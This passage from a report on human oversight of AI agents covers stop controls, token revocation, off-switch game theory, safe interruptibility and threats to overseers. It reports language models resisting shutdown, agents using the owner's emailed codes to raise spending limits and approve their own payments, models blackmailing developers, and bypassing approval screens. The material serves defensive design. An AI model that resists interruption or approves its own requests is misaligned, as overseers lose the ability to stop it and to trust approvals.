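| Withdraw its credentials | The authorisation server issues no new tokens | The portal may accept the old token until 12:50 |
| Stop the helpers and tasks it started | The helper ends and the 15:00 email stays unsent | The paper order remains cancelled |
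| Reverse what it did | The firm reinstates the order | The supplier has already read the earlier offers |

### Ending the process

An agent may be in the middle of a tool call when someone stops it. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the stop controls of six open-source frameworks, the software libraries with which developers build agents. They included LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. Khan's standard was that once a person has paused or cancelled a run, or its time limit has passed, none of the actions under control should take effect. None of the six frameworks met this standard in full. Khan found several kinds of failure:

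- A tool that runs in a separate thread can finish after the framework has confirmed the cancellation. The overseer sees that the run has stopped, and the email goes out a moment later.
- The same can happen after a time limit expires.
- If an agent requests two actions in one step and the first needs approval, the second can go ahead while the person is still deciding. This happened in all five frameworks that have an approval step before an action.
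- Some frameworks repeat a step from its beginning when the run resumes, so a payment from before the pause could go out twice.

In 1,200 runs with live models, an action went ahead during an approval pause 215 times. On a more realistic set of customer-service tasks, however, the models made their changes one at a time, so the problem didn't arise. Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that holds every action during a pause and refuses any that arrive after a cancellation. The gate is effectively a reference monitor, and it blocked every failure Khan measured. These results come from one researcher testing his own remedy, and the gate works only if the agent has no other route to its tools.

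A developer also has to decide how often the harness checks for a stop. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) compares checking once per step, which adds little overhead but can let a tool start after the stop, with checking before every tool start and every new request to the model. A stop must also close any open approval request. Otherwise, the clerk could approve an action at 12:05 for an agent that the overseer stopped at 12:00.

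The message that the model receives about a stop matters if the agent later resumes. In the harness that the paper examines, when a stop closed an approval request, the model received a refusal and an instruction not to retry. Nobody had refused the request, so the resumed agent might avoid an action that its user wanted. The paper recommends testing a stop in every phase of a run and repeating timing-sensitive tests thirty times, because such faults appear only occasionally.

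### A token that outlives the agent

From 12:00, the authorisation server can refuse to issue the assistant new tokens. But the token from 11:50 stays valid until 12:50 at every service that checks tokens offline, because such a service verifies the issuer's signature and the expiry time without contacting the issuer, and pressing stop changes neither. API Evangelist (2026), a blog on software interfaces, explains that a signature proves that a trusted issuer made a statement but doesn't show whether the issuer has since withdrawn it.

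If the helper or a thief also has the token, either could still place or cancel orders in the firm's name for 50 minutes after the assistant's process is ended. Tying the token to a key, as the invoice firm did for payments, stops a thief who has copied only the token, but not a helper that shares the key.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard request that invalidates a token. Servers must support it for refresh tokens, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens. The standard only recommends supporting it for access tokens, which the program presents to services. A product can therefore comply with the standard and still be unable to cancel the access token that an AI agent is using.

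The standard is also designed for the program that holds the token to send the request, for instance when a user logs out of an app. The overseer can't rely on a misbehaving agent to do this, so she needs her own way to cancel the agent's tokens at the server. The standard permits this but doesn't specify how to do it. Even then, cancelling the tokens has no effect at a portal that never contacts the server.

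Token introspection solves this problem by letting a service check a token's current state with the authorisation server (Lodderstedt and Dzhuvinov, 2025). If the supplier's portal did this for every request, it would refuse the assistant's first request after the server had cancelled the token. Each check would delay the request, and the portal would need a rule for times when the server is unreachable. If the portal reused each answer for a minute to save time, the assistant could keep its access for up to a minute after the token was cancelled.

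A simpler remedy is to make tokens expire sooner. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) gives five minutes as an example. A token issued at 11:58 would then expire at 12:03, and the server would refuse to renew it. At one request a second, an agent could still make 300 requests in five minutes, compared with 3,000 in 50 minutes. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) therefore proposes limiting the number of operations as well. Limiting a token to 20 operations, for example, would restrict the damage an agent could do with it, however late the cancellation takes effect.

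Delegation makes tokens harder to revoke. Some tokens let an agent derive a narrower token for a helper without contacting the server, so the server may have no record of the helper's token. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls revocation along such a chain largely unsolved, although a newer standard, the Shared Signals Framework, can notify other services of a revocation in near real time. The paper on capability tokens describes another option, in which every token refers to the one it came from and the service checks the whole chain. Revoking the agent's token then disables the helper's too, but each check takes longer as the chain grows.

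The firm could also avoid giving the agent a usable token. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends this in *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026). The agent puts a placeholder in its requests. All its outgoing traffic passes through a program called a proxy, which replaces the placeholder with the real token. At 12:00, the firm closes the proxy to the assistant and its helper. The token is valid for another 50 minutes, but neither agent has ever held it. This is probably the most practical solution for a firm whose suppliers check tokens offline, because the suppliers don't have to change anything.

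### Helpers, queues and scheduled tasks

Stopping the assistant's process and revoking its token won't stop the 15:00 email, because the mail program has already accepted it and will send it under its own rights. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a similar case. Before it is shut down, an agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with a provider. The operator then receives confirmation that the agent has been cancelled, revokes its token and sees its process exit. A remote worker process still picks up the message and turns the reservation into a purchase.

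Deleting everything the agent was connected to would be too crude, because the helper may also be comparing delivery notes for another clerk, whose work is unrelated to the dispute. Zhu and Wang let such a helper continue if the other clerk's authority is sufficient on its own, but they require a new authorisation check that records the change.

Their procedure for a complete stop has four steps:

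1. The authorisation server retires the grant under which the agent worked, so nobody can derive new rights from it.
2. Every service involved starts refusing actions that depend on that grant.
3. The services account for everything they accepted before they started refusing, including messages that were in transit between them.
4. An independent checker declares the stop complete, incomplete or indeterminate. Silence from a service counts as indeterminate, however long the checker waits.

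The second step was necessary in simulated tests without real providers. A scheduled action still took effect when the operator only cancelled the task or when the server only retired the grant, but it failed once the service was refusing such actions.

The procedure works only if every service supports it. Zhu and Wang prove that if a service offers no way to inspect, block or expire its pending work, nobody outside it can tell whether a stop is complete or an action is still waiting. The supplier's portal may well be such a service, in which case the overseer would have to treat the stop as unconfirmed and phone the supplier.

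To stop a helper agent, an overseer also has to know that it exists. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends registering every agent with its owner, its tools and its right to create other agents. It distinguishes four states: registered, active, suspended and retired. An overseer can therefore suspend an agent while she investigates, and retire it later without deleting the records of what it did. She may have to withdraw an agent's rights often, since the reasons for doing so include a change of model, corrupted memory and an unusual pattern of requests.

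### Controls that the agent can't reach

Under the Singapore meeting's principle of interruptibility, people must be able to stop an agent and reverse its actions, and the agent must be unable to tamper with the controls for either. In the companion report, developers are responsible for building these controls outside the agent's reasoning, as privileges of the surrounding system.

If the overseer in the supplier dispute types "stop" into the chat, the model receives it as more text, along with the supplier's emails and anything hidden in them. It may follow the instruction, misinterpret it or give more weight to another one. A command to the operating system to end the process doesn't depend on how the model interprets it.

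IMDA advises putting the kill switch, the rules for outgoing network traffic and the logging on a separate control plane. A control plane is the part of a system that manages the other parts, and the agent should have no access to it. OpenClaw, for example, runs with its user's permissions by default, so it could end a stop program that runs under the same user account. The firm could run the stop program on another machine, or at least under an account that the agent can't use. IMDA also recommends testing such restrictions by attempting forbidden actions, because a written network rule may not be in force.

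In China, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" in highly autonomous systems. A circuit breaker stops the assistant automatically, for example when it sends more than five offers in an hour. One-click control lets a person stop it quickly. If the button only ends the assistant's process, the overseer still has to find the token, the helper and the scheduled email herself, so the firm should make the same button revoke the token, stop the helper and cancel the email.

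Huawei's policy for agents on its HarmonyOS operating system forbids them to disable the "back" key or the functions that end a program. Disabling these would trap the user inside the agent's interface.

### Stopping in a safe state

A sudden stop can do harm. A scrapyard crane lifts steel with an electromagnet. If someone cuts the power, the steel falls on anyone underneath, so the operator has to lower the load before switching off the magnet. Machine designers distinguish an immediate power cut from a controlled stop, in which the motors stay powered until they have brought the machine to rest. The designers have to choose between the two in advance, because an operator has no time in an emergency to work out which is safer.

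Stopping an agent partway through a task can also do damage. If the overseer stops the assistant after it has cancelled one paper order but before it has placed the replacement, the firm may run out of paper. If she stops the invoice agent after the bank has accepted a payment but before the agent has marked the invoice as paid, the next run may try to pay it again. The firm could mark the points in each task where stopping is harmless and give the overseer two commands, one that stops the agent at the next such point and one that stops it at once. She would use the second when letting the agent continue to that point would do more damage than leaving the task unfinished.

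The companion report describes several responses milder than ending the process. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework has a "containment ladder" that starts by slowing down the agent's tool calls, then isolates sensitive resources and, in critical cases, uses a kill switch from which the agent can't recover. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, distinguishes between stopping the agent, referring the problem to a person and retrying with a revised plan. Starting with a mild response makes sense when the overseer is unsure whether anything is wrong, but each step takes time. The companion report leaves the thresholds to the deployer, who knows the consequences of a delay.

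Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, measured the effects of different responses in a smart home. A planning agent gave an assistant a faulty schedule. The assistant answered people's questions and sometimes switched a lamp, while a separate automation agent ran two other devices without using the schedule. The alarm came 15 seconds after the assistant had started work. These are averages over five runs:

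| Response to the alarm | Faulty lamp commands | Faulty answers | Commands from the healthy automation agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the faulty schedule | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the assistant's whole team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all devices | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, narrowest cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Blocking the schedule came too late, because the assistant had already read it. Blocking all devices also disabled the automation agent, which was not at fault. Airlock, the researchers' own system, records which agent has used whose output and stops only the work affected by the fault. Its narrowest intervention removed only the right to switch the lamp, because the researchers had classed answers as harmless.

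In this test, Airlock's quarantine did no better than stopping the assistant's team, except when the alarm came before the assistant had read the schedule. Quarantine then led to nine correct answers and stopping the team to none, but just blocking the schedule preserved all 45. The best response therefore depends on how far the fault has spread. After the late alarm, the next faulty lamp command typically came within eight seconds, and some stop commands took more than two seconds to arrive. A person can't choose a response that quickly, so the firm has to decide beforehand.

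### Reversing what the agent did

Stopping the assistant doesn't reinstate the cancelled paper order. In a risk management framework, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI argue that agents need "undo" and rollback functions in addition to a way to stop them. Google Cloud has proposed grouping an agent's actions so that people can reverse each group as a unit. If an agent replaced an order, the group would contain both the cancellation and the new order. According to the companion report, whoever controls the environment an agent runs in is responsible for reversing the agent's effects there.

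It matters that the agent is stopped before its actions are undone. If the firm reinstates the cancelled order while the agent is still running, the agent may cancel it again. Once the overseer has withdrawn the agent's credentials, however, the agent cannot undo its own actions, so a separate program with its own rights is a better choice for the clean-up.

The agent's memory may need reversing too. IMDA warns that hidden instructions can persist in memory across restarts, so an agent that a thief has manipulated might start following his instructions again as soon as someone turns it back on. After a compromise, IMDA advises rebuilding the agent's environment from a clean copy and checking its stored memory and the services it was connected to. These steps don't undo effects outside the firm's systems, such as an offer made to a supplier. Reversing those often means apologising or paying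 compensation.

### The off-switch game

Access control limits an agent's ability to interfere with its off switch, but it doesn't determine whether the agent has a reason to try. In experiments, some language models have resisted attempts to shut them down. An agent can have a reason to resist even without a survival instinct, because it can't complete its task once it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The firm can block every way it has thought of to interfere with the switch, but an agent with a reason to look might find another.

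*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) examines when an agent would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the paper's model, a robot can carry out an action without giving the person a chance to intervene, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. The robot's only aim is to produce as much value for the person as possible, but it is uncertain what she values.

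Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The expected values are:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Deferring to a person who never errs: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because she stops the action only when it is bad. The gain of 4 over acting at once is the expected harm she prevents. This gain depends on her decision reflecting whether the action is good or bad. If lightning struck the switch half the time regardless of the action, waiting would be worth only 1, compared with 2 for acting at once, and the robot would do better to act.

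Real people make mistakes. If she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, deferring is worth 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*. At an error rate of 20%, deferring is worth 4, still more than acting at once. At 40% it is worth 2, the same as acting at once, and above 40% the robot has a reason to bypass her.

When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, and the robot thinks its action is more likely good than bad, this threshold means the robot should defer as long as the person errs less often than the robot would by acting. Here the robot would be wrong 40% of the time. A robot that is 95% sure of its action would defer only to someone who errs less than 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence, and argue that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

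An overseer who approves almost everything because of approval fatigue misses errors and also gives the robot less reason to keep her off switch. Suppose she stops 5% of bad actions and 3% of good ones, roughly the refusal rates in Anthropic's data on permission prompts. In the example, deferring to her prevents 0.05 × 4 = 0.20 of expected harm and loses 0.03 × 6 = 0.18 of expected benefit, so it is barely worthwhile. If the action were good with probability 0.9, deferring would prevent only 0.05 of expected harm and lose 0.27 of expected benefit.

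Human error is less of a problem in the paper's own model, because people err less when more is at stake. The probability that the person allows an action worth *U* is 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 5, she makes the wrong decision about 12% of the time when the stakes are 10, and about 45% of the time when they are 1. The robot therefore has more reason to defer to her when the stakes are higher.

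Making a robot more uncertain about what people want than the evidence justifies, even for the sake of safety, reduces the value it creates, and the loss increases with the number of actions it can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff. Uncertainty gives a robot more reason to defer to a person who sometimes errs, but a robot that is too uncertain defers so readily that it is of little use.

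### Objections to the game

The most important objection is that a real agent may not have the aim that the game assumes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) states the premise that the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. If the assistant's objective is instead to settle the dispute at the lowest price, the overseer's judgement is useful to the assistant only if it helps to lower the price. Developers have no reliable way to give a language model the assumed aim, or to verify that a model has it. The game therefore describes a property worth building into agents, but doesn't predict how existing agents will behave.

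The robot also defers less as it learns, because the more accurately it can predict what the person wants, the less it gains from waiting for her decision. This is harmless if its predictions are right. But if it has confidently learned the wrong thing, it will have little reason to defer when she most needs to stop it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out a further limitation, which is that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about her preferences in their game. With another source, the robot might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source and then decide for itself. For example, the assistant could read the clerk's old emails to find out which settlements he had accepted.

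According to the 2025 paper, the original mathematical analysis was not a fully developed game in the technical sense, and a later version that fixed this was artificial. The paper models the problem as a signalling game, in which the person sends the robot a message about her preferences, and shows that she has no incentive to lie. This strengthens the argument but keeps the premise about the robot's aim.

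### Safely interruptible agents

Training could also give an agent a reason to avoid the off switch. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns which ones earn a reward. Suppose the invoice agent earns points for finished payments, and the overseer often interrupts it when it handles foreign invoices. Foreign invoices then earn it fewer points, so it may learn to avoid those invoices or the interruptions.

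*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a small simulated world for testing whether an agent avoids being interrupted. On the way to its goal, the agent crosses a tile where it has a 50% chance of being interrupted. A button elsewhere disables the interruption, and the agent earns the most reward by pressing it first. A well-designed agent would be indifferent to interruptions and leave the button alone.

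Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong defined this goal precisely in 2016 and called it safe interruptibility. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) sets out their definition. While someone is pressing the stop button, the agent has probability θ of following a separate interruption policy, such as standing still. Otherwise it follows its own policy. The agent is safely interruptible if the policy it learns despite the interruptions approaches the policy that would be best without them.

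Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Suppose the best action after opening a foreign invoice is worth 10, but half the time the overseer replaces it with a pause worth 0. A domestic invoice is worth 7, and the overseer never interrupts the agent while it handles one. The learning method Sarsa values a choice by what the agent actually does next, so it values foreign invoices at about 5 and learns to prefer domestic ones. Q-learning values a choice by the best action available next, even when the overseer prevents that action, so it values foreign invoices at 10 and keeps choosing them.

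The guarantee for Q-learning holds only if the agent keeps exploring and θ starts below 1 and approaches it gradually. Some presses of the button therefore have no effect early in training, which may be acceptable in a simulation but hardly in a factory. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) criticises the dependence on a slow enough schedule and proposes that pressing the button should instead switch the agent's inputs to a simulation in which it seems to carry on working and earning reward. This protects the button only as long as the agent can't distinguish the simulation from its real task.

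The result also covers few of today's agents. Developers train language models first largely to predict text, and then through reinforcement learning. For the second stage they usually use policy gradient methods, which adjust the model's behaviour directly according to the reward it earns. *AI Safety Gridworlds* notes that these methods are not safely interruptible as they stand, although a simple modification sometimes makes them so. Even where the guarantee holds, it concerns only what an agent learns from interruptions during training. An agent that can plan might still work out from a description of the off switch that disabling the switch would help with the task.

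Indifference also has a disadvantage, because a safely interruptible agent learns as though the stop had never happened. In the off-switch game, the robot can learn from a stop, which is evidence that the action was bad. If the overseer interrupts the assistant because its offers to the supplier are too generous, the assistant will make equally generous offers when it resumes, unless someone also changes what it is rewarded for.

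## Threats to the overseers and their tools

Even if an agent never resists its off switch, someone still has to notice that it has gone wrong and turn it off. A thief who wants the invoice agent to keep paying him could therefore target the overseer instead of the agent. He could steal her password, falsify what her screen shows or bribe her to ignore the payments.

*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight itself as a system that needs protection. Five of the seven researchers work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, and the other two, Kevin Baum and Markus Langer, also helped to define the four conditions for an effective overseer. The first version of the paper listed eleven kinds of attack. In March 2026 the researchers reorganised it as a threat model, which sets out what needs protection and where an attacker could get in.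 They consider three kinds of attacker: criminals who want a ransom, foreign governments that target critical infrastructure, and AI agents that try to evade oversight.

### The parts of the model

In the model, an oversight system has six parts that exchange information. Ditz and colleagues illustrate it with an eye clinic, where software examines patients' retinal scans and suggests a diagnosis and treatment. The last column of the table applies the same parts to the invoice firm.

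| Part | Eye clinic | Invoice firm |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Patients, and the doctors who use the suggestions | Suppliers and the clerk |
| AI system | The scanner and its diagnostic software | The invoice agent |
| Overseers | The doctors | The overseer |
| Oversight software | The workstation where doctors examine the scans | The screen with the "hold" and "stop" commands |
| Superiors | The chief physician and the business director | The finance director |
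| External advisory board | Bodies that issue medical guidelines | The outside auditor |

An attacker has three entry points: the users' access to the AI system, the overseers' login, and the overseers' superiors, whose instructions the overseers normally follow. The third is easy to overlook because the attacker may not need to break into a computer. A convincing phone call from someone claiming to be the finance director may be enough.

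The model also distinguishes five privilege levels. In computer security, a privilege is usually a right over data or software, such as reading a file or installing a program. Ditz and colleagues also count the right to intervene in the AI system's operation. This makes the overseer's account in the invoice firm much more important, because she can hold any payment and stop the agent. An ordinary security review might pay her little attention, since she can't approve payments, edit the log or install anything. The firm's five levels might run from the suppliers, who can only send invoices, through the clerk, the manager and the overseer to the administrator, who maintains the access matrix.

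The threat model's assets, the things an attacker might damage, include the overseers' login details and the users' data. There are also seven abstract assets. Three are the traditional aims of computer security: confidentiality, integrity and availability. The other four are the conditions for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Adding these four brings in harms that a conventional review would miss. For example, an attacker could cause approval fatigue by making the AI system ask for one trivial confirmation after another, which damages the overseer's self-control without stealing data or breaking any program.

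### Six kinds of threat

Ditz and colleagues use STRIDE to find the threats, a checklist named for the initials of six kinds of threat. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg described it at Microsoft in 1999.

| Threat | Meaning | Example in the eye clinic | Proposed countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Using someone else's credentials | An email that seems to come from IT support persuades a doctor to reveal her password | Training, encryption, intrusion detection |
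| Tampering | Maliciously changing a system | A patient wears contact lenses that make the software misread the scan | Transparency, red teaming |
| Repudiation | Carrying out forbidden operations | A visitor connects a device that types commands on the doctor's computer | Red teaming, transparency, training |
| Information disclosure | Reading data without permission | A visitor whom staff have left alone copies patient records | Encryption |
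| Denial of service | Keeping legitimate users out | An attack on the hospital's network disables the doctors' workstations | Network management, intrusion detection |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining extra rights within a system | An attacker takes over the scanner and reaches files that it has no right to read | Red teaming, transparency |

Intrusion detection means monitoring computers and networks for signs of an attack, and network management includes filtering out floods of malicious traffic. In red teaming, an independent group plays the attacker to find weaknesses. Transparency here means giving people information about the system's components and training data so they can detect manipulation more easily.

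Ditz and colleagues define "repudiation" as carrying out prohibited operations, although the word normally means denying an action. They also call the device in their own example a tampering attack. The example still fits the usual meaning of repudiation in one respect, because the log would show the visitor's commands under the doctor's name.

For the clinic itself, they suggest that computers accept only devices on an approved list and that staff never leave patients alone with the equipment. They acknowledge that blocking every external device would be safer but could make the system unusable.

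### The invoice agent's overseer

The same checklist applies to the invoice firm. A thief with the overseer's password could see which payments she has held and stop the agent at any time. A passkey like the manager's would prevent this, because the overseer would have no password to reveal. But the thief could phone her, pretend to be a technician from the agent's provider, and claim that warnings about changed bank accounts are a display fault. She would then ignore the warnings while logged in under her own name. The firm could prevent this by requiring her to call the provider back on a known number before acting on any such advice.

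An attacker can tamper with the information an overseer receives or the commands she sends. He could hide a change to a supplier's account number by showing the old number on her screen. He could also intercept her command to stop the agent and send back a false message that it has stopped. Encryption with a check for alterations protects the connection, but it does not help if the attacker controls the software that runs her screen. The overseer should therefore be able to confirm a stop from a second device, for instance by checking that no new payments appear in the payment program's log.

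An attacker can also leave the payment details alone and change only the explanation beside them to say that the account matches the verified list. Ditz and colleagues argue that a false explanation can be more dangerous than none, because the overseer thinks she understands the system.

Records can protect an honest overseer too. Suppose she lets a fraudulent payment through and says her screen showed the usual account. If the log records only that she was signed in, nobody can tell whether she was careless, dishonest or deceived. The software should also record what it displayed to her, in a place that neither she nor the software's administrator can edit.

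Information disclosure matters because a thief who learns what triggers the overseer's warnings can avoid them. If her software flags payments above €1,000, he can send invoices for €960. The firm should protect its warning limits as carefully as its bank details.

A denial of service attack could disconnect the overseer's screen at the invoice firm while the agent keeps preparing payments. The eye clinic's scanner also keeps working when the network is down, but nobody can effectively oversee the results. The invoice firm could set the payment program to block payments whenever the overseer is offline. An attacker could then stop all payments by attacking her screen, but late payments are usually easier to put right than fraudulent ones. A clinic with an emergency patient might reasonably choose to keep using the scanner without oversight.

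Ditz and colleagues' six general countermeasures don't include access control, although it would help against several of these threats. Against elevation of privilege, for example, red teaming and transparency can reveal that an account has too many rights, but someone still has to remove those rights. To counter insiders, the paper's first version recommended audit frameworks with a reliable audit trail, but the revised list leaves them out. A firm that uses the model should add access control and these audit frameworks to the list. Ditz and colleagues call their countermeasures a minimal set and leave the evaluation of their effectiveness to future research.

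*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its models can't secretly pursue goals of their own. It warns that if AI systems help write the monitors and logging systems that later oversee AI, oversight becomes part of the attack surface instead of an independent safeguard. The invoice firm could reduce this risk by keeping its agents out of the overseer's software, or at least by having every change to it reviewed by a person who understands the code.

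### Agents that approve their own requests

The threat model is theoretical, but later experiments have tested one of its threats, in which an AI agent acquires its overseer's rights. In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) gave agents a digital wallet with a daily spending limit. Raising the limit required a code that the wallet's operator emailed to the owner. The agents could read the owner's email, as many personal assistants can.

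The researchers asked each of ten models, 20 times, to pay three invoices that together exceeded the limit. They instructed the agents to act only on the user's wishes and didn't mention the limit. Nine models used the emailed code to raise the limit in at least one run, although nobody was attacking them. When the researchers added an email encouraging the agents to do this, only seven models did, because some recognised the manipulation. In a third test, the researchers asked the agents only to summarise the inbox, but five models raised the limit and paid an attacker who had impersonated the owner by email.

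"At least one run" is a low threshold. The rates varied widely between models, and more capable models were not clearly better or worse. Still, an approval step that occasionally fails without an attacker is a weak safeguard for large payments. The operator, Circle, now warns against this configuration in its documentation.

Breckenridge and colleagues prove that when an agent controls the computer through which a person sends her approval, the service receiving it can't distinguish her approval from the agent's unless something trusted is outside the agent's control. This could be a separate phone, secure hardware in the computer or a visit to a bank branch. A trusted device must also be able to prove that it generated the key that signs the approval, because otherwise the agent could present its own key as hers. According to the paper, many common tools, including authenticator apps, don't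 meet these requirements. The researchers built a prototype, Countersign, that uses ordinary phones and asks the person to press a button or confirm with a fingerprint or similar check.

The stricter version of their definition also covers a person who tries to hand her approvals to the agent, like the manager who gave it her password before going on holiday. If her key couldn't leave her phone, she would have to take the phone with her and approve the payments herself, or leave it with a colleague. The paper explicitly excludes the case of a manager who approves everything without reading it.

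The action shown to the overseer must also match the action the computer takes. *ASTELD* (2026) reports that attackers could bypass the approval system of OpenClaw, the open-source agent, through several published vulnerabilities, because the command on the screen differed from the one the computer ran. Even a careful overseer would have been fooled. The invoice firm's payment program already ties the manager's approval to the details it shows her. Those details should appear on her phone, because an agent that controls her computer could alter them on its screen.

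### Threats and bribes

None of these protections helps if the overseer works for the thief, because her passkey is genuine, the connection is secure and the log is accurate. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) points out that insiders start with legitimate credentials and so avoid the elaborate intrusion that an outsider needs.

STRIDE was designed for threats to software products, so it is an awkward fit for threats to overseers. Threatening an overseer's family, for example, doesn't involve using a stolen identity, altering a program or blocking access. Ditz and colleagues address coercion and bribery mainly through their countermeasures for repudiation, but the conditions for an effective overseer describe the damage better. Bribery changes the overseer's intentions, while coercion takes away her self-control, because she may see that a payment is wrong and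 be unable to act on it.

The paper proposes mostly organisational remedies. Training can teach overseers to recognise manipulation and let them practise their response. Rules can require them to disclose conflicts of interest, and a secure whistleblowing channel lets them report threats. The paper offers no evidence of how well the training works. Training may help more against deception, where the overseer wants to do the right thing, than against a bribe that she wants to accept.

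Screening is also limited. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that the commercial background checks most technology companies use can't identify people who are financially vulnerable to blackmail or susceptible to coercion, and calls for vetting closer to a government security clearance. Leading AI developers have far more resources than the invoice firm, but according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), they have acknowledged that they can't yet defend themselves against sophisticated insiders, such as those who work with a foreign intelligence service.

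Access control can make corruption harder by requiring two people to approve each large payment, but a thief who knows who they are can bribe both. If the software instead picks two of five trained reviewers at random for each payment, there are ten possible pairs, so a thief who has bribed two reviewers has a one in ten chance of getting both for a particular payment. Otherwise, at least one honest reviewer sees the thief's forged invoice. A small firm may not have five trained reviewers.

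Oversight software could also accept a duress code, like those on burglar alarms that appear to switch the alarm off but secretly call for help. An overseer threatened into releasing a held payment could enter the code. The payment program would then appear to release the money, but would keep holding it and alert the firm's security staff.

### What insider threat programmes add

Organisations dealt with dishonest and careless employees long before AI. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps operators of critical infrastructure set up insider threat programmes. CISA's *Insider Threat 101 Fact Sheet* (2024) recommends limiting or monitoring access, detecting improper actions, assessing how serious a threat is and forming a team from several disciplines. According to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026), CISA's revised guide of September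 2026 would have physical security, human resources, information technology, legal and privacy staff on the team.

Such a team can connect facts that mean little separately. Human resources may know that the overseer is in a bitter dispute over her pay, the IT department may see that she has started signing in at night, and her manager may notice that she now holds very few payments. Each fact has innocent explanations, but together they justify a conversation with her and a second look at the payments she let through.

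The firm should take care in how it monitors its overseers. Ditz and colleagues warn that a malicious insider could create a "culture of fear" that discourages overseers from doing their job. Heavy surveillance by a well-meaning employer might have a similar effect. An overseer who expects an investigation whenever her figures change may hold just enough payments to look normal.

The revised guide also covers employees who leave against their will. It recommends coordinating with IT and security staff, removing physical and remote access according to the risk, and recovering equipment. If the employee is an overseer, the firm also has to appoint and train a replacement before it removes her rights, so that someone can always stop the agent.

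Quick containment matters because the agent keeps working in the meantime. Research that CISA cites put the average time to contain an insider incident at 81 days. At 1,000 payments a month, the invoice agent would prepare about 2,700 in that time.

Reports differ on how much the insider threat guide says about AI. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* describes the AI content as limited to AI that manipulates or deceives employees. Security Today reports that the guide also warns that insiders with privileged access could corrupt a model's training data or change its parameters. In both accounts, the guide treats AI mainly as something people use or attack.

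*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) treats the AI system itself as a possible insider. It extends the standard definition of insider risk, the misuse of authorised access in ways that could do damage, to models whose goals differ from what people intended. Its examples include a model that blackmails its developers or the organisation using it. An overseer's own AI system could therefore coerce her, which connects the two halves of the threat model.

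*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compared a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, with insider risk guidance from the UK's National Protective Security Authority. It found that the case did not cover the possibility that an AI might have a bad influence on employees or help a malicious employee become more skilled. A firm can limit an agent's influence on the employee who oversees its payments by letting it send her only payment details in a fixed format, so that it has no opportunity to argue with her. She would then lose the agent's explanations, which sometimes help reviewers find mistakes.

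### When the superior is the problem

An overseer's manager can weaken oversight without bribes or threats by moving her to other work, rewriting the rules on when she may stop the agent, or rewarding her for letting payments through quickly. Ditz and colleagues describe all three as ways for a malicious insider to undermine oversight, but a manager who only wants to save money might do the same things.

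*AI Integrity* (2026) similarly notes that executives at AI companies can often override security controls and find a justification for unusual access. At the invoice firm, the finance director could ask the administrator to withdraw the overseer's right to stop the agent. The firm could require the auditor's approval for any such change and automatically send the auditor a record of it.

The overseer also needs someone outside the hierarchy to turn to. In the eye clinic example, the advisory board sends binding guidelines to the doctors, but the list of information flows has no channel from the doctors back to the board. This is probably an omission in the diagram, since the paper's section on training mentions whistleblowing channels. It is still worth correcting, because if complaints can only go through the finance director, a complaint about him will reach him first.

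A conflict of interest can arise even when everyone is honest. Ditz and colleagues describe one such conflict, "role duality", which occurs when the same person uses an AI system and oversees it. For example, a doctor who accepted a wrong diagnosis from the system may later discover the mistake while overseeing it, and reporting it would mean reporting her own medical error. Ditz and colleagues recommend several layers of oversight that divide power between different people.

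Gaube and colleagues show how this could work in a hospital. The radiologist uses the AI system, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for a decline in the system's performance. A separate compliance layer can require the developers to retrain the model. The invoice firm is too small for all these roles, but it can at least ensure that the overseer never reviews a payment she approved while standing in for the manager.

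## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents in July 2026

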